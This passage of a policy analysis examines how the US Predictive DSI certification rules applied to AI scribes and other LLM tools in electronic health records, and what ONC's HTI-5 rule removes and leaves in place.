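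MIE stated that it "does not rely on representative datasets or automated systems" to ensure validity and fairness. Instead, clinicians flag problems and the company investigates them. This can catch obvious mistakes, but a doctor who sees one note at a time is unlikely to notice that an AI scribe omits more from the notes of patients who speak with an accent. eClinicalWorks withholds demographic details that a tool does not need and, where it considers the risk high enough, checks whether outputs differ between groups. Comparing outputs is more informative for an LLM, because a transcript can reveal a patient's age or background even if the software doesn't supply it.

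Measures designed for generated notes would help. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* suggests monitoring the length of ambient notes, because a long note may contain more detail but takes longer to check and can obscure important information. It cautions that length does not prove quality. Michael Craige argued in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* that the source attributes mainly served hospital purchasing and quality staff, who needed a standard basis for comparing vendors. Without common measures for generated text, those staff could compare the stated limitations of two AI scribes but not how accurately they write.

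### One scribe, two sets of duties

The HTI-1 duties may apply to an AI scribe in one clinic but not to the same scribe in another. HIT Consultant reported in August 2025 that the team behind Scribematic, an AI scribe, had launched a version for EHR vendors to embed in their products. A clinic benefits from the duties if its certified EHR includes that version, because the EHR developer supplies the scribe, but not if the clinic buys the scribe directly and connects it to its records.

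An EHR developer that embeds another company's scribe needs information that only that company has. Flatiron, which makes a record system for cancer clinics, reported that it builds no Predictive DSIs itself but collects risk management documents for those it supplies. It uses a questionnaire to ask the outside company how that company handles each of the eight risk characteristics and what oversight it has. Flatiron deploys a tool only if the answers are satisfactory, so the rule's duties can affect a scribe's maker through a contract even though the rule does not regulate that maker directly.

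Makers of AI tools could also voluntarily seek outside certification. Drummond, which certifies health software, created a risk management certification for Predictive DSIs and awarded the first one to Ozwell, which it described as ambient documentation technology. A hospital buying a scribe separately could ask for such a certificate.

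## What coverage still means after the HTI-5 rule

Nonalgorithmic reports that on December 28, 2026, HTI-5 will end the two main duties that came with a Predictive DSI, source attributes and intervention risk management. The definition itself apparently stays in the regulations, so an LLM tool can still be a Predictive DSI, but that status will require very little of its developer under the certification program. A clinic that gets an AI scribe inside its certified EHR will then have no more right to information about it than a clinic that buys the same scribe directly.

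### What ONC removed

ONC published its proposal on December 29, 2025 and accepted comments until February 27, 2026. The proposal would remove 34 of the program's 60 criteria and revise seven others. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called the plan "one of the most consequential shifts in federal health IT policy in years".

Criterion (b)(11) was among the seven. ONC proposed to delete the source attribute and risk management requirements but keep the requirement that certified software let users activate Predictive DSIs. It also proposed to narrow the data that such tools must be able to use to a specified list that included clinical notes.

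ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026, and it is much milder overall than the proposal. It removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. Landi (2026) wrote in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC had "significantly scaled back its approach". The biggest change from the proposal was ONC's decision to keep 13 privacy and security criteria it had planned to remove. Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that ONC also postponed its decisions on the separate information blocking rules, which prohibit obstructing the exchange of records.

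*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the deleted provisions: paragraphs (iv) and (v) of the criterion, on source attributes; paragraph (vi), on risk management; and a provision elsewhere that required developers to review and update both. These deletions match the proposal, so ONC probably kept the activation requirement too.

*HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026) reports that most of the rule takes effect on December 28, but some revisions don't take effect until January 2027 and one not until 2030. The HTI-1 duties are still law until the changes take effect.

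### What the definition still decides

The final rule's chapter on terms and definitions covers "Base EHR", "Common Clinical Data Set" and two terms used to identify medical devices. ONC did not list Predictive DSI there or in the proposal. The definition in 45 CFR 170.102 therefore seems to be unchanged, as do the difficulties it creates for LLMs.

In the proposed rule, ONC looked forward to "artificial intelligence (AI)-enabled" software for exchanging records, and in the final rule it wrote "super intelligence" instead. The change doesn't affect the definition of a Predictive DSI, which uses neither term. Both versions of the passage also mention LLMs, in connection with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for applications to supply them with information. ONC evidently expects LLMs to work with data from certified records, but the passage doesn't affect which LLMs are Predictive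 DSIs.

ONC also mentioned predictive and generative AI together when it explained its reasons for HTI-5, but this passing phrase is poor evidence of whether it counts generative tools as predictive. The phrase suggests that ONC thought the duties it was removing applied to some generative tools, since otherwise it had little reason to mention them. But a vendor that wanted to keep its scribe out of the category could take it to mean that ONC regards generative AI as different from predictive AI. ONC's answers on LLMs in HTI-1 were much more specific, and it has not withdrawn them.

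Within the certification program, the activation requirement is probably the main requirement that still depends on the definition of a Predictive DSI. If the final text follows the proposal, certified software must let users switch on a Predictive DSI that works from the listed data. An assistant that summarizes old clinical notes would fit well. The requirement may matter less for a scribe, which works mostly from a recording of the visit, or a reply-drafting tool, which works largely from the patient's message. The list limits only what certified software has to support, so a scribe that works from audio can still be a Predictive DSI.

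This requirement will do little to help a hospital learn how a tool works, because the developer will no longer have to describe the tool.

The classification also matters for the nearly two years when the duties applied. Some vendors left note-drafting tools off their lists of Predictive DSIs. HTI-5 ends their future duties, but that does not mean ONC accepted their reading of the definition. Still, ONC seems unlikely to pursue old omissions, given its current view of the requirements.

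### ONC's reasons

ONC's main argument was that clinicians did not use the source attributes. In the proposal, ONC said there was no public sign that any clinician had opened one. According to Gayed, ONC concluded in the final rule that clinicians in high-pressure work made little use of them.

This may well be true, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Hospitals and vendors have little reason to publish how often staff open a particular screen. The duties were less than a year old when ONC proposed to abolish them. HTI-1 also allowed a hospital to limit access to the people who buy and install software, in which case its clinicians could not have opened the attributes.

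ONC also said that it had not seen benefits that justified the cost. It had earlier estimated benefits of up to $3 billion over ten years in the treatment of sepsis, and it argued in the proposal that these had not materialized. That is a fair criticism of its forecast, but hospitals use conventional risk scores for sepsis, so the forecast's failure is weak evidence of whether a buyer would benefit from information about an AI scribe.

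ONC argued that the burden of compliance discouraged investment. HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $108.1 million a year from 2027, or $1.55 billion in present value. The present value is roughly the annual saving continued forever and discounted at 7% ($108.1 million divided by 0.07). Both figures cover the whole rule, including the 14 deleted criteria, so neither gives the cost of the source attributes alone.

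ONC also complained that the requirements treated vendors unevenly, because they affected a relatively small group of developers. This argument is especially strong for LLM tools, since specialist companies sell many of the scribes and the requirements didn't apply when they sold them directly to a clinic. ONC itself had limited the requirements to developers of certified software in HTI-1, and it had few ways to make the treatment more even. Because the certification program is voluntary, ONC could not impose the same duties on companies that sell no certified software, but it could lift them from the companies that do.

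Finally, ONC argued that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Tom Keane, who heads ONC, said that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling", according to Nonalgorithmic. ONC had also used the word "floor" in HTI-1, to describe the source attributes.

### Objections to the removal

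A large majority of public comments opposed removing the model card, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that its real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. These teams could ask for the attributes before a tool went live and later compare the vendor's description with how the tool performed.

ONC acknowledged that transparency has value but removed the requirement anyway. Its evidence about clinicians does not really answer the objection, because a purchasing team might read the attributes only once, before signing a contract, and that could still affect which scribe a whole hospital uses. The commenters' case is also incomplete, because they described what these teams could do with the information but gave no figures for how many did it.

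ONC was more receptive to a similar argument about privacy and security, and it kept those criteria. Providers had warned that if certification no longer covered these functions, they would have to check for themselves that the software had them. Small and rural providers were the most worried, because they have the least power to negotiate contracts.

Gayed defends treating security and AI transparency differently, arguing that security that buyers cannot easily verify should stay under federal rules, while the market can decide how vendors explain their AI. But buyers such as small clinics can't easily verify an LLM's training data, test results or validation either. A better defense of ONC is that a certification body can test whether software has a security function, whereas HTI-1 set no minimum for a model's quality or for how informative its source attributes were.

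Michael Craige's argument in The Regulatory Review, made before the rule was final, has the same weakness. Craige cited estimated hallucination rates of 8 to 20 percent and argued that the government was about to weaken oversight at a bad time. Hallucinations are false statements that a generative model presents as fact, so this concern applies directly to scribes and chat assistants. However, the source attributes never required developers to report a hallucination rate, although HTI-5 does remove a standard place where a hospital might have found one.

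In its comment to ONC about the model card, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label. It described HTI-1 as a response to the spread of automated tools "trained on electronic health records". That description fits a tool that scores sepsis risk better than a general-purpose LLM, which is trained mostly on other text.

Nonalgorithmic contrasts HTI-5 with WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest approved more than half of them, raising the total to 84%. These figures are public because Medicare kept records and a lawsuit forced their release. The example is a good argument for recording what happens to an AI tool's output, such as how often doctors correct a scribe's draft. It is a weaker argument for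 the source attributes, which mostly described a tool and its testing and did not include a log of corrections.

Vendors were happier with the outcome. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health record systems, was "pleased to see" that ONC had adopted a number of recommendations from the association and others, including some made before the rulemaking began. Its statement did not mention AI or the model card, so it doesn't show how much this part of the rule mattered to its members.

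### The rules that remain

Two other bodies of federal law can still apply to an LLM tool in an EHR, and neither uses the Predictive DSI definition. The nondiscrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers tools, automated or not, that a health care provider uses "to support clinical decision-making". ONC refused to add the word "clinical" to its own definition, so an LLM that suggests billing codes could be a Predictive DSI but fall outside this rule. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination, which is difficult with an LLM that reads free text. FDA law applies only if the software is a medical device. Arnold & Porter's *ONC Final Rule Focuses on AI and Algorithm Transparency* (2024) explains that a Predictive DSI may be a device, decision support that the law exempts,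 or software outside the FDA's authority. A scribe that only drafts notes is less likely to be a device than a tool that recommends treatment.

For everything else, a hospital has to rely on its contract with the vendor. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and to ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. Asking again is especially useful for LLMs, because a vendor can replace the model behind a scribe without changing the screen. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* points out that contracts and market demand may well preserve some of the old practices under the criteria that ONC proposed to drop. A contract can also avoid the dispute over the definition by naming the scribe, the drafted replies and the chat assistant individually. A large hospital system can probably insist on such terms,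 but a small practice may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.
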